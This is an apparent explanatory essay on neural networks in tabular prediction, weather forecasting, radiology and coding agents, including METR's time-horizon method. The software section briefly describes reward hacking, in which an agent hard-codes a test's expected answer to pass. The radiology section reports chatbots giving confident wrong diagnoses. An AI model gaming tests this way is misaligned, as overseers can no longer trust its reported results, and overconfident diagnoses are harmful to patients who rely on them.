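|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| Heart | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
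| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.819 | 0.817 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 | 0.792 | 0.789 |

The network's three wins are roughly within the margins of error, but its losses on the two intensive-care datasets are well outside them. Those two datasets come from very large collections of hospital records, so size may be part of the reason, though that would be hard to square with the company's results on a million rows. A version of the network with half of its 24 blocks simplified scored within 0.003 of the full one on every dataset, which suggests that even this fairly small network is bigger than it needs to be. Another medical comparison gives its finding in its title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

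A bank or hospital would therefore be wise to test both methods on its own records, which takes little effort. The newer method has attracted commercial interest. University of Freiburg's *From a Nature paper to a billion-dollar investment by SAP* reports that SAP, a large supplier of business software, will buy Prior Labs and invest more than €1 billion over four years. The investment reflects SAP's expectations but doesn't show how many predictions companies already make this way.

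### Size, speed and reasons

**Table size** is a problem because the network compares rows with one another. A hundred times as many rows means 10,000 times as many comparisons. TabPFN-3 first condenses each row into a single list of numbers, so the computation needed to compare rows no longer depends on the number of columns. Prior Labs has shown leading results for tables with a million rows and 200 columns, or 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Many companies have bigger tables and would have to use a sample. Above 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3 uses a small tree model to choose the most useful columns.

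The 2025 version of TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to make one prediction from a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. TabPFN spent most of that time reprocessing the past rows. It can save the results and reuse them, which makes later predictions much faster. For a million rows, TabPFN-3 has to keep about 7 gigabytes of saved results for each of the several passes whose predictions it averages.

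Lenders often have to give reasons for refusing a loan. A common technique called SHAP estimates how much each column raised or lowered a prediction by comparing predictions with and without that column, across combinations of the other columns. Ten columns have 1,024 possible combinations, so this takes a long time with a slow model. Prior Labs reports that reusing saved results makes it up to 120 times faster. SHAP works for both trees and networks, and Hollmann and colleagues argue that TabPFN's patterns are easier to interpret because they are smoother than CatBoost's. SHAP can show that low income lowered a score, but not whether that was reasonable. TabPFN's answer depends directly on the past borrowers in its input, so a bank that wants to reproduce a decision years later has to keep that table, or the saved results, as well as the model.

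### What a clear definition can predict

Database lookup is more exactly defined than prediction from tables, and large networks have been less useful for it. As with sorting a list, a network could at best match the accuracy of existing programs, and it would be slower and use more memory because of its size. Predicting which borrowers will repay their loans leaves room for improvement, because no program is right about every borrower. A model that helps a lender avoid a few more bad loans can be worth using even if each prediction takes a thousand times as long.

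A precise definition makes a network easier to train. "Fill in the last column" is the same task in every table, which is why a computer could generate 100 million practice examples. A computer can also generate unlimited practice examples for lookup, but nobody has found a good reason to train a large network on them. A forecaster learns less from asking whether a task is well defined than from asking how many mistakes the current method makes, how serious they are and how long users can wait for an answer.

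Two tasks with the same definition can suit different models. Deciding on a business loan and checking a card payment for fraud both mean predicting a yes or no from a row of a table. A loan applicant can easily wait 0.2 seconds for a large neural network's prediction. But a card network that checks 5,000 payments a second would need about 1,000 processors at that speed if each handled one payment at a time, and only one processor at CatBoost's speed. A bank could therefore sensibly use a large neural network for loans and boosted trees for payments.

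## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting, like predicting loan repayments, could be improved by a better method, but conventional forecasting uses far more computation. A conventional ten-day global forecast takes a supercomputer about an hour, so a large neural network needs less computation than the existing method.

### Two ways to calculate the weather

A physics-based forecast starts with an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Measurements leave large gaps, so software takes an earlier short-range forecast and corrects it with new measurements, a process called data assimilation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this with around 60 million observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and other stations (ECMWF, 2025). The result, called an analysis, gives temperature, wind, humidity and other values at every point on a global grid.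 A program then uses the laws of physics to calculate how those values will change over a short period, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. ECMWF's version is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and for years its most detailed single forecast was called HRES.

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, replaces the physics with a learned step. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and produces the state six hours from now (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). The software feeds each output back in as input, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or 236 million numbers, while the network has only 36.7 million weights.

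The network learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made ERA5 by running one version of its physics-based system over decades of old observations, which filled the gaps between them consistently. The years 1979 to 2017, at four states a day, provide about 57,000 examples of how the atmosphere changed over the next six hours. Later in training, the network had to predict up to 12 steps in a row, so that it would also get better at predicting from its own imperfect output.

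### GraphCast and the trouble with averages

Forecasters usually score a single forecast by its root mean square error (RMSE). They square each error, average the squares and take the square root. If a forecast misses the temperature by 1, 2 and 3 degrees on three days, the RMSE is √((1 + 4 + 9) ÷ 3) ≈ 2.2 degrees. This is higher than the average miss of 2 degrees because squaring gives large misses more weight.

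Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on weather from 2018, which they had excluded from its training data. They compared it with HRES on 1,380 targets, each a quantity at one height and one time ahead, such as temperature near the ground three days ahead. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, far above the weather people experience. The targets did not include rain, because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU.

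A low RMSE can hide a serious fault, because a forecast that averages the possible outcomes can score better than one that predicts any of them. Suppose a storm has an even chance of hitting a town, where the wind will reach 30 metres per second if it does and 10 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20 is always wrong by 10, so its RMSE is 10. A forecast of either 10 or 30 is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, so its RMSE is √((0 + 400) ÷ 2) ≈ 14. The forecast of 20 has the lower RMSE, although a wind of 20 never happens. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, so its forecasts became blurrier the further ahead they went. To check whether this explained its success, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts by whatever amount gave the best score, and GraphCast still had the lower error on 88% of targets.

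Forecasters usually deal with uncertainty by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one way the weather could develop. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduces a neural network that generates such ensembles. At each step, the network refines random noise into a plausible next state, so different noise gives a different but equally sharp forecast.

Ensembles need a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the average distance between the members and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between the members themselves, and lower is better. In the storm example, an ensemble with 25 members at 10 and 25 at 30 scores 10 − 5 = 5 whichever outcome occurs, while both kinds of single forecast average 10. On weather from 2019, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4%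 of 1,320 targets. One 15-day forecast took about eight minutes on a TPU, and many chips can produce the members in parallel.

An ensemble also helps people decide when to act. If moving relief supplies costs a twentieth of the harm a heatwave would do to an unprepared population, moving them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5%. Price and colleagues found that, for someone facing that choice, GenCast's forecasts of very rare heat one day ahead were worth 1.9 times as much as ECMWF's, measured by the gain over relying on long-run averages.

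### In daily use

ECMWF put its neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in February 2025 alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. In July 2025 it added an ensemble of 51 forecasts, which it said was up to 20% better than physics-based models on many measures. The ensemble was also more than ten times faster and used about a thousandth of the energy. The second version of AIFS went live in May 2026 and added waves and snow cover. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that its errors in wave height are around 10% lower than those of the IFS.

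The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025. Its single-forecast network, AIGFS, finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing its physics-based counterpart needs. TechSpot noted that such savings exclude the energy used in training. That energy adds little per forecast when a network is in constant use. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, training the current ensemble took about a week on 32 GPUs. The centre makes 51 forecasts four times a day, or about 74,000 a year. Spread over one year, training takes roughly four minutes of one GPU's time per forecast, not counting experiments and earlier versions.

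Hurricane forecasters have adopted neural networks especially quickly. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that by September the model had predicted 2026 storm tracks more accurately than any other public model and the centre's own forecasts. When Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf coast in October, conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. Google's model correctly picked the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Isaias is only one storm, but track errors over two seasons are good evidence that the model is accurate.

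The German and Canadian weather services also run their own neural networks. Neural networks have not replaced physics-based forecasting. In November 2026 the US weather service introduced a new physics-based system for detailed, hourly forecasts over North America, described in CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026).

### What the networks still borrow

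Operational networks depend on physics-based systems in two ways. They learn mainly from ERA5, a record of past weather produced with a physics-based model, and they start every forecast from an analysis that a physics-based system helped to produce. Some researchers have recently built networks that forecast directly from observations.

The upgrade of the IFS in May 2026 showed how this dependence can make forecasts worse. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (*Farewell to the external AI models*, 2026) had tested six systems on two months of analyses from the new version. The IFS improved, two older networks were about as accurate as before, and GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the first AIFS got worse. Clare and colleagues reported that the AIFS's errors for temperature near the ground increased by up to 20%.

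The networks that became less accurate were those whose developers had given them extra training on recent analyses. That training had improved their accuracy but made them more sensitive to the kind of analysis they started from. ECMWF fixed most of the problem by training the second AIFS on prototype data from the upgraded system, though a small loss remained in the Arctic. It stopped running the outside networks in real time, partly because newer ones performed better. Anyone who runs a network on another centre's analyses may have to retrain it when that centre improves its model's physics.

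### Weather beyond the records

Record-breaking weather tests how a network handles distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it is used on. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the hottest, coldest and windiest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid point and calendar month. They then identified the cases in 2020 that broke these records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

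GraphCast and two other networks, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly did well against HRES over the whole year. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range, and its advantage was largest a few days ahead. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

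Two replies in October 2026 objected that these networks were trained to predict an average. In the storm example, a forecast of 20 is the correct average, but it is 10 too low every time the storm hits. The objection is fair, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a forecaster who picks 10 or 30 at random is also 10 too low on average when the storm hits. Committing to one outcome therefore would not by itself have made HRES less biased.

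The replies' tests of ensembles are more persuasive. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the operational version of GenCast, and GenCast's successor, WeatherNext 2. They counted how often a record temperature exceeded the prediction of every ensemble member. They also used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not).

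| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

A standard statistical correction, which many weather services already apply, removed the physics-based ensemble's disadvantage in the first column but not in the second. The networks' lead also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. The table uses ECMWF's analysis, on which both networks had trained. The lead was much smaller when measured at weather stations, where 50–52% of records were hotter than every member of the networks' ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the uncorrected physics-based one.

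Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested ensembles from four neural networks on the same year. With ERA5 as the truth, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time tested, from two to ten days. Results for wind were mixed, and one small network did worse throughout. For heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on one score came from cases in which no record was broken. It raised fewer false alarms than the physics-based ensemble but was hardly better when a record did occur. Only 28 cases went far beyond the old heat records, too few to say much about the most extreme events.

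Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-evaluated the older networks. For heat and cold records in 2020, those networks beat HRES when every system was scored against ERA5, but lost to it when every system was scored against ECMWF's analysis. Zhang and colleagues had scored each system mainly against its own reference, as is usual. For wind records, HRES predicted the strength better with either reference.

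Zhang and colleagues had expected ensemble networks to forecast record-breaking weather poorly too. That now looks wrong for temperature, but the question is still open for heavy rain and tropical cyclones, which neither reply tested. One promising remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data, since a climate model can generate storms and heatwaves worse than any on record.

### Weak storms and rain in the desert

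Neural networks have been better at predicting where a cyclone will go than how strong it will be. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists winds that are too weak around cyclones. This happens because training on squared error smooths out the peaks, and a grid with points 28 km apart can't show narrower ones. The IFS has less of this problem because its grid is 9 km. NOAA's first AIGFS also predicted tracks better than its physics-based counterpart but intensity worse. A 2026 update changed the error measure used in training and included further training. NWS, the US weather service, credits these changes with better forecasts of cyclone intensity and rain, and less blurring. But a hurricane researcher told Meszaros that by the end of the 2025 season, Google's hurricane model was among the best at predicting both strength and path.

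Other errors come from the lack of built-in physics. The AIFS has sometimes forecast rain without cloud, and light rain in parts of the Sahara where it looked impossible. At a few fixed points, including one in the English Fens, it forecast rain day after day under clear skies, occasionally 25 mm a day. ECMWF traced this to training that gave soil moisture too much weight, so the network had learned a false link between wet soil and rain. Retraining with a hundredth of that weight removed the error without reducing the forecasts' overall accuracy.

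Engineers can also build in simple limits, such as no negative rainfall. The second AIFS ensemble has these limits, which reduced the false drizzle. But limiting each value doesn't make the values consistent with one another. The usual scores barely reflect this consistency, so someone also has to look at the maps. Clare and colleagues found that the new single-forecast AIFS represented rising and sinking air much more realistically, but this did not directly improve its scores.

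### Why this task suited networks

Weather services had collected observations for decades, and physics-based systems had already turned them into complete, consistent training examples, such as those in the ERA5 dataset. Few other professions have anything comparable. Physics-based forecasting also required so much computation that a network could save a great deal of it even if it only matched the older method's accuracy, whereas finding a record in a database already takes too little computation for a similar saving.

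Forecasts can be scored quickly and without a panel of experts. A three-day forecast made on Monday can be checked on Thursday at thousands of places, and a centre that runs several systems can score them all on the same weather. This let ECMWF test networks from Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Nvidia before relying on one of its own. The dispute over records shows that people can still disagree about which measure to use, but they can settle much of the argument by rescoring the same forecasts with a different measure.

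Forecasters also didn't have to choose between neural networks and physics-based models, because they were used to comparing several models that disagreed and could add a network to the set. NOAA went further and combined its network ensemble with its physics-based one. The combination consistently beat both ensembles in early tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). This gives weather services a practical reason to keep paying for the supercomputers that run physics-based models.

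## Reading medical images

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience that people should "stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Hinton thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were also on stage and nobody objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that networks would outperform radiologists from his advice to stop training them.

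The advice now looks wrong. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reported that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, and that the American College of Radiology expected the number of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. Radiology is still among the best-paid specialties in US medicine. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, from a company that sells AI for radiology, cites Royal College of Radiologists figures showing that UK demand for imaging rose by 8% in 2024 while the workforce grew by 4.7%. That is about 3% more work per radiologist. The college projects a 40% shortfall of radiologists by 2030 if the trend continues.

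Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together.

Besides analyzing images, radiologists decide which findings matter for a particular patient, advise other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Image analysis ranges from looking for one disease in a standard picture to reporting everything abnormal in a scan of several hundred images. The evidence for networks is much stronger for single-disease searches than for full reports.

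### Looking for one disease

Breast screening is unusually well suited to neural networks. Every woman gets the same kind of X-ray, a mammogram, for the same reason, and the only decision is whether to call her back for more tests. In traditional screening, two radiologists read each mammogram.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a network could replace most of the second readings. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with the network. According to Lund University, the network gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The network also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

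The network reduced the reading workload by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves about 1.1, so most mammograms had only one reader.

The number of interval cancers is a better test of whether screening has improved than the number of cancers it finds, because some of the extra cancers found may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the network and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women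 compared with 93. ecancer correctly reported this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether the network was appreciably worse than a second radiologist, and it wasn't.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 73.8% for double reading and significantly higher with the network, according to epocrates. The other results imply about 80% with the network. If double reading missed 1.76 cancers per 1,000 women and caught 73.8% of cancers, it caught about 5.0 per 1,000. Screening with the network caught 29% more, or about 6.4, and missed 1.55, and 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly get the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups, so the network did not find more cancers simply by calling more women back.

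Some networks look for diseases that radiologists wouldn't expect to see. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained one to find pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, on which early tumours are almost invisible to people. In a review of scans from 20,530 people, it found 31 lesions that doctors had missed, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). The academy spends two or three years on each new disease, and one of its engineers wondered whether they would finish in a lifetime.

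### Permission to sell, and evidence of use

Companies have produced hundreds of these tools. To sell one in the US, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology's share at 76%, or about 1,230 devices.

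The list doesn't record whether any hospital bought a device or how many scans the device reads, so it doesn't show how many are in regular use. Some tools have been widely used. According to 新智元, DAMO Academy's COVID-19 tool analysed more than 800,000 CT scans at nearly 600 institutions. But that is little evidence of how much the other thousand or so are used.

Very few of the devices have evidence that they improve patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Radiology had the smallest share of devices with registered trials of any major specialty, at 0.3%, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. MASAI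 is clearly exceptional, although a registry search can miss trials that don't name the product. Software that only measures the size of an organ may not need a large trial.

### Reading the whole scan

In September 2026, DAMO Academy and a university hospital in Hangzhou published a network called DAMO RADAR in the journal *Science*. It looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs on CT scans taken with contrast dye. The developers trained it on scans paired with radiologists' existing reports, so doctors did not have to outline every tumour by hand.

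Earlier attempts to learn from reports had worked poorly on the abdomen, because a small abnormality is hard to detect among hundreds of images of mostly normal tissue. RADAR's developers watched radiologists and saw that they check one organ at a time, so they built the network to do the same. It first locates each organ, then learns to match that part of the scan with the sentences about it in the report. To check a new scan for a condition, it measures whether the organ more closely matches a description of the condition or a description of its absence.

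The developers compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals on scans from 300 patients. On average, it did better than 23 of them, and the other three, all senior, did slightly better than it did, as the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reported. Fifteen of the 26 were junior, but RADAR also beat eight of the 11 seniors. This is good evidence that it can read images at an expert level for many conditions. In ordinary practice, though, radiologists would also know the patient's symptoms, medical history and blood test results.

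#### Chatbots on hard cases

Unlike RADAR, which handles one part of the body, general-purpose language models accept any image, and doctors already consult them. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked ten radiologists and trainees whether they used consumer chatbots for difficult cases, and found that such use was widespread. The sample is tiny, but patients also upload their scans to chatbots, so the quality of the answers matters.

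For RadLE, Datta and colleagues selected 50 difficult cases, each with a single correct diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

Three months later, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the same group tested a new Google model on the same cases. The model scored 51% through the ordinary website and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning. It identified an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem. The cases were chosen to be hard, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a model would be right on a routine chest X-ray.

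The second version of the test, RadLE 2.0, came out in 2026 and covered 16 models and 200 cases. It also collected a confidence rating with each answer and accepted "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

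The difference between those two results comes from how the test treats guessing. Each of the 200 cases is worth up to ten points, for a maximum of 2,000. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 60% right earns 1,200 points and loses 800, for a total of 400. If it answered "I don't know" on half of the cases it got wrong, it would score 800 without diagnosing any more cases correctly. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. The models designed for medicine were among those that declined too rarely, attempting nearly every case and often giving wrong answers with high confidence.

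Newer versions of some of these models are already out, and accuracy has risen so fast that the remaining gap on hard single images may soon close. Models still struggle to work through a real scan. *ABRA* (2026) tested agents that operated the software radiologists use to view scans. The agents could use the software, but they usually failed to find what to mark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 for marking findings when the test supplied them, but 0.02 when it had to find them itself. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The best score without supplied findings was 0.25, from Gemini 3 Flash.

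A model can also score well without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared models with human readers on chest X-rays. The open model Gemma-4-26B scored 69%, within the three readers' range of 59% to 81%. But a model can sometimes get the answer right without the X-ray, for example by assuming that a patient has the condition the question mentions, when most patients in the test do. That assumption would give the wrong answer for patients who don't have the condition.

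### When the hospital changes

A network trained on one hospital's records learns from that hospital's scanners, patients and doctors' habits. It may be less accurate at another hospital, where all of these may differ. This problem, called distribution shift, also affected weather networks when ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model.

RADAR was slightly less accurate at new hospitals. Its average AUC, the ranking measure also used in the TabPFN tests, was 0.913 on 39,160 examinations at the home hospital and about 0.895 at eight other centres, according to 新智元. RADAR therefore ranked a patient without the condition above one who had it in 8.7% of pairs at home and about 10.5% elsewhere, an increase of about a fifth. The comparison is rough because each of the other centres tested only 68 to 136 of the 146 conditions.

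The AUC can also miss a serious problem, because it measures only the ranking of scores. Suppose a hospital investigates every scan with a score above 50, and a new scanner produces brighter images that raise all the scores by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but every healthy patient who would have scored between 40 and 50 now gets a false alarm.

A network's warnings can become less useful when fewer patients have the disease, even if it reads their scans just as well. Suppose a network has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. If 100 of 1,000 patients at a specialist hospital have the disease, the network flags 90 of them and 90 healthy people, so half of its warnings are right. At a clinic where only ten in 1,000 have it, the network flags nine of them and 99 healthy people. Only one warning in 12 is then right, and doctors at the clinic would soon start ignoring them.

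RADAR did well in another unfamiliar setting, with an average AUC of 0.904 for 17 conditions on 27,267 emergency scans, but its tests at the eight other centres used past records. AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* describes a July 2026 review that found the same limitation across general imaging networks, whose evidence came mostly from public benchmarks, past records and controlled settings. A hospital can partly protect itself by first running a network on its own old scans and choosing its own threshold for a warning.

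### Doctors and networks together

With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and they spent 30.7% less time on each scan. In some tests, junior radiologists with RADAR caught more disease than senior ones without it.

How much a network adds depends on whether the doctor still makes an independent judgement. Suppose a doctor misses 20% of tumours and a network misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 2%. If the doctor instead accepts every all-clear from the network, together they miss 10%, the same as the network alone. This over-reliance is more likely when the model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

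Doctors who get used to a network may also become worse at working without one. The Decoder describes a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Among doctors who regularly used AI, the detection rate for growths that can become cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without it, a drop of about a fifth. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

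Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Hangzhou hospital, has a similar worry about her trainees. She told 新智元 that they write reports of nearly senior quality with AI but go back to writing like juniors without it. She would have doctors read each scan first, then let the network check it, and work out why they had missed anything it found. That should preserve their skills and independence, but it would probably give up much of the time saved. A senior radiologist at her hospital needs 20 to 30 minutes to read an abdominal CT scan, so doctors will be strongly tempted to look at the network's answer first.

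### Letting a network read alone

European rules already allow software to read some medical images without supervision. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that Vara's software was certified in September 2026 to report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's review.

The US has been more cautious. Companies usually get an AI device onto the market by showing the FDA that it is similar to an earlier one. In April 2026 the agency refused to exempt radiology AI from this review because it was concerned about uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring devices after they go on sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It is still working out how to regulate devices that generate text, and took comments on a discussion paper until October. In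 November it gave priority status to Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports, as the company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That status can speed up a review but doesn't allow the company to sell the software.

Liability gives hospitals a reason to keep a doctor involved. When a radiologist signs a report and misses a cancer, the patient knows whom to hold responsible. If a network produces the report without a radiologist's signature, the patient may have to establish whether the hospital or the network's manufacturer was at fault. A manufacturer might reasonably prefer to sell its network as an aid to radiologists, even if the network is accurate enough to work alone.

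Financial incentives affect which uses spread and how rigorously they are tested. A public screening programme that pays for two readings saves money as soon as a network replaces one of them. US insurers generally pay for a doctor's interpretation, so a practice that buys software benefits mainly if its radiologists read more scans. Lunde lists poor financial incentives among the reasons companies don't run rigorous trials, along with the rule that lets a new device rely on its similarity to an old one.

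The case for unsupervised reading is strongest in screening, because nearly all the scans are normal. By the earlier estimate, about eight in every 1,000 women in MASAI's network group had a cancer, including those that screening missed. Suppose a network picks out the least suspicious half of the mammograms, and that half contains only 1% of the cancers. A radiologist would have to read 6,250 of those mammograms to find one cancer. As with checking invoices, radiologists may do more good by spending those hours on other patients, especially where radiologists are in short supply.

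The weakness of this argument is that the 1% has to hold at every clinic, even after a clinic changes its scanner or the company updates its software. If the figure doubled to 2%, an audit of 10,000 of the dismissed mammograms would typically find about three cancers instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be chance. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the problem, but some would take two years to appear. MASAI can't settle the question because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. A trial in which no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms would settle it, but it would need to be very large to detect such a small difference.

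The case for unsupervised reading is much weaker for scans that could show almost anything. Doctors order these scans because something seems wrong, so a much smaller share of them are normal, and a network that covers 146 conditions can still miss one it doesn't cover.

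## Writing software

A programmer can often find a mistake in seconds by running a test, whereas a cancer that a radiologist or a network misses may take two years to be discovered. A test is a short program that gives other code an input and compares the output with the right answer. For code that adds up an invoice, one test might supply two items costing $20 and $30 with 10% tax, and check that the total is $55. A large project can have thousands of tests, which a computer runs automatically.

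During training, tests score a network's practice attempts, and the training process adjusts the network's weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning. When the network is in use as an agent, tests let it correct its own code without waiting for a person. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the three measures on which AI progress had sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. It cautioned that progress on other work might not have sped up in the same way.

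Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, so the invoice code might pass them all and still mishandle a refund. An agent can also pass the test above by writing code that returns $55 for every invoice, a kind of cheating known as reward hacking.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how well agents write software is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

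1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (√(1 × 4) = 2). When METR has no usable times for a task, it estimates the length instead.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for passes that came from cheating.
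3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which means that doubling the length always cuts the odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from one hour to two or from ten to 20. The software picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

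A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

The set that METR used for most of 2026 included few long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it contained 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

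### From 50% to 99%

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Those two points are enough to work out the rest of its curve.

A 50% chance of success is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so quadrupling the odds requires a task about 5.5 times shorter (1,020 minutes ÷ 186). On this curve, each further quadrupling shortens the task by the same factor. A 99% chance is odds of 99 to 1, about 3.3 quadruplings from even odds, so the task must be roughly 280 times shorter (5.5^3.3) than 17 hours, or between three and four minutes.

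| Chance of success | Length of task for a human expert |
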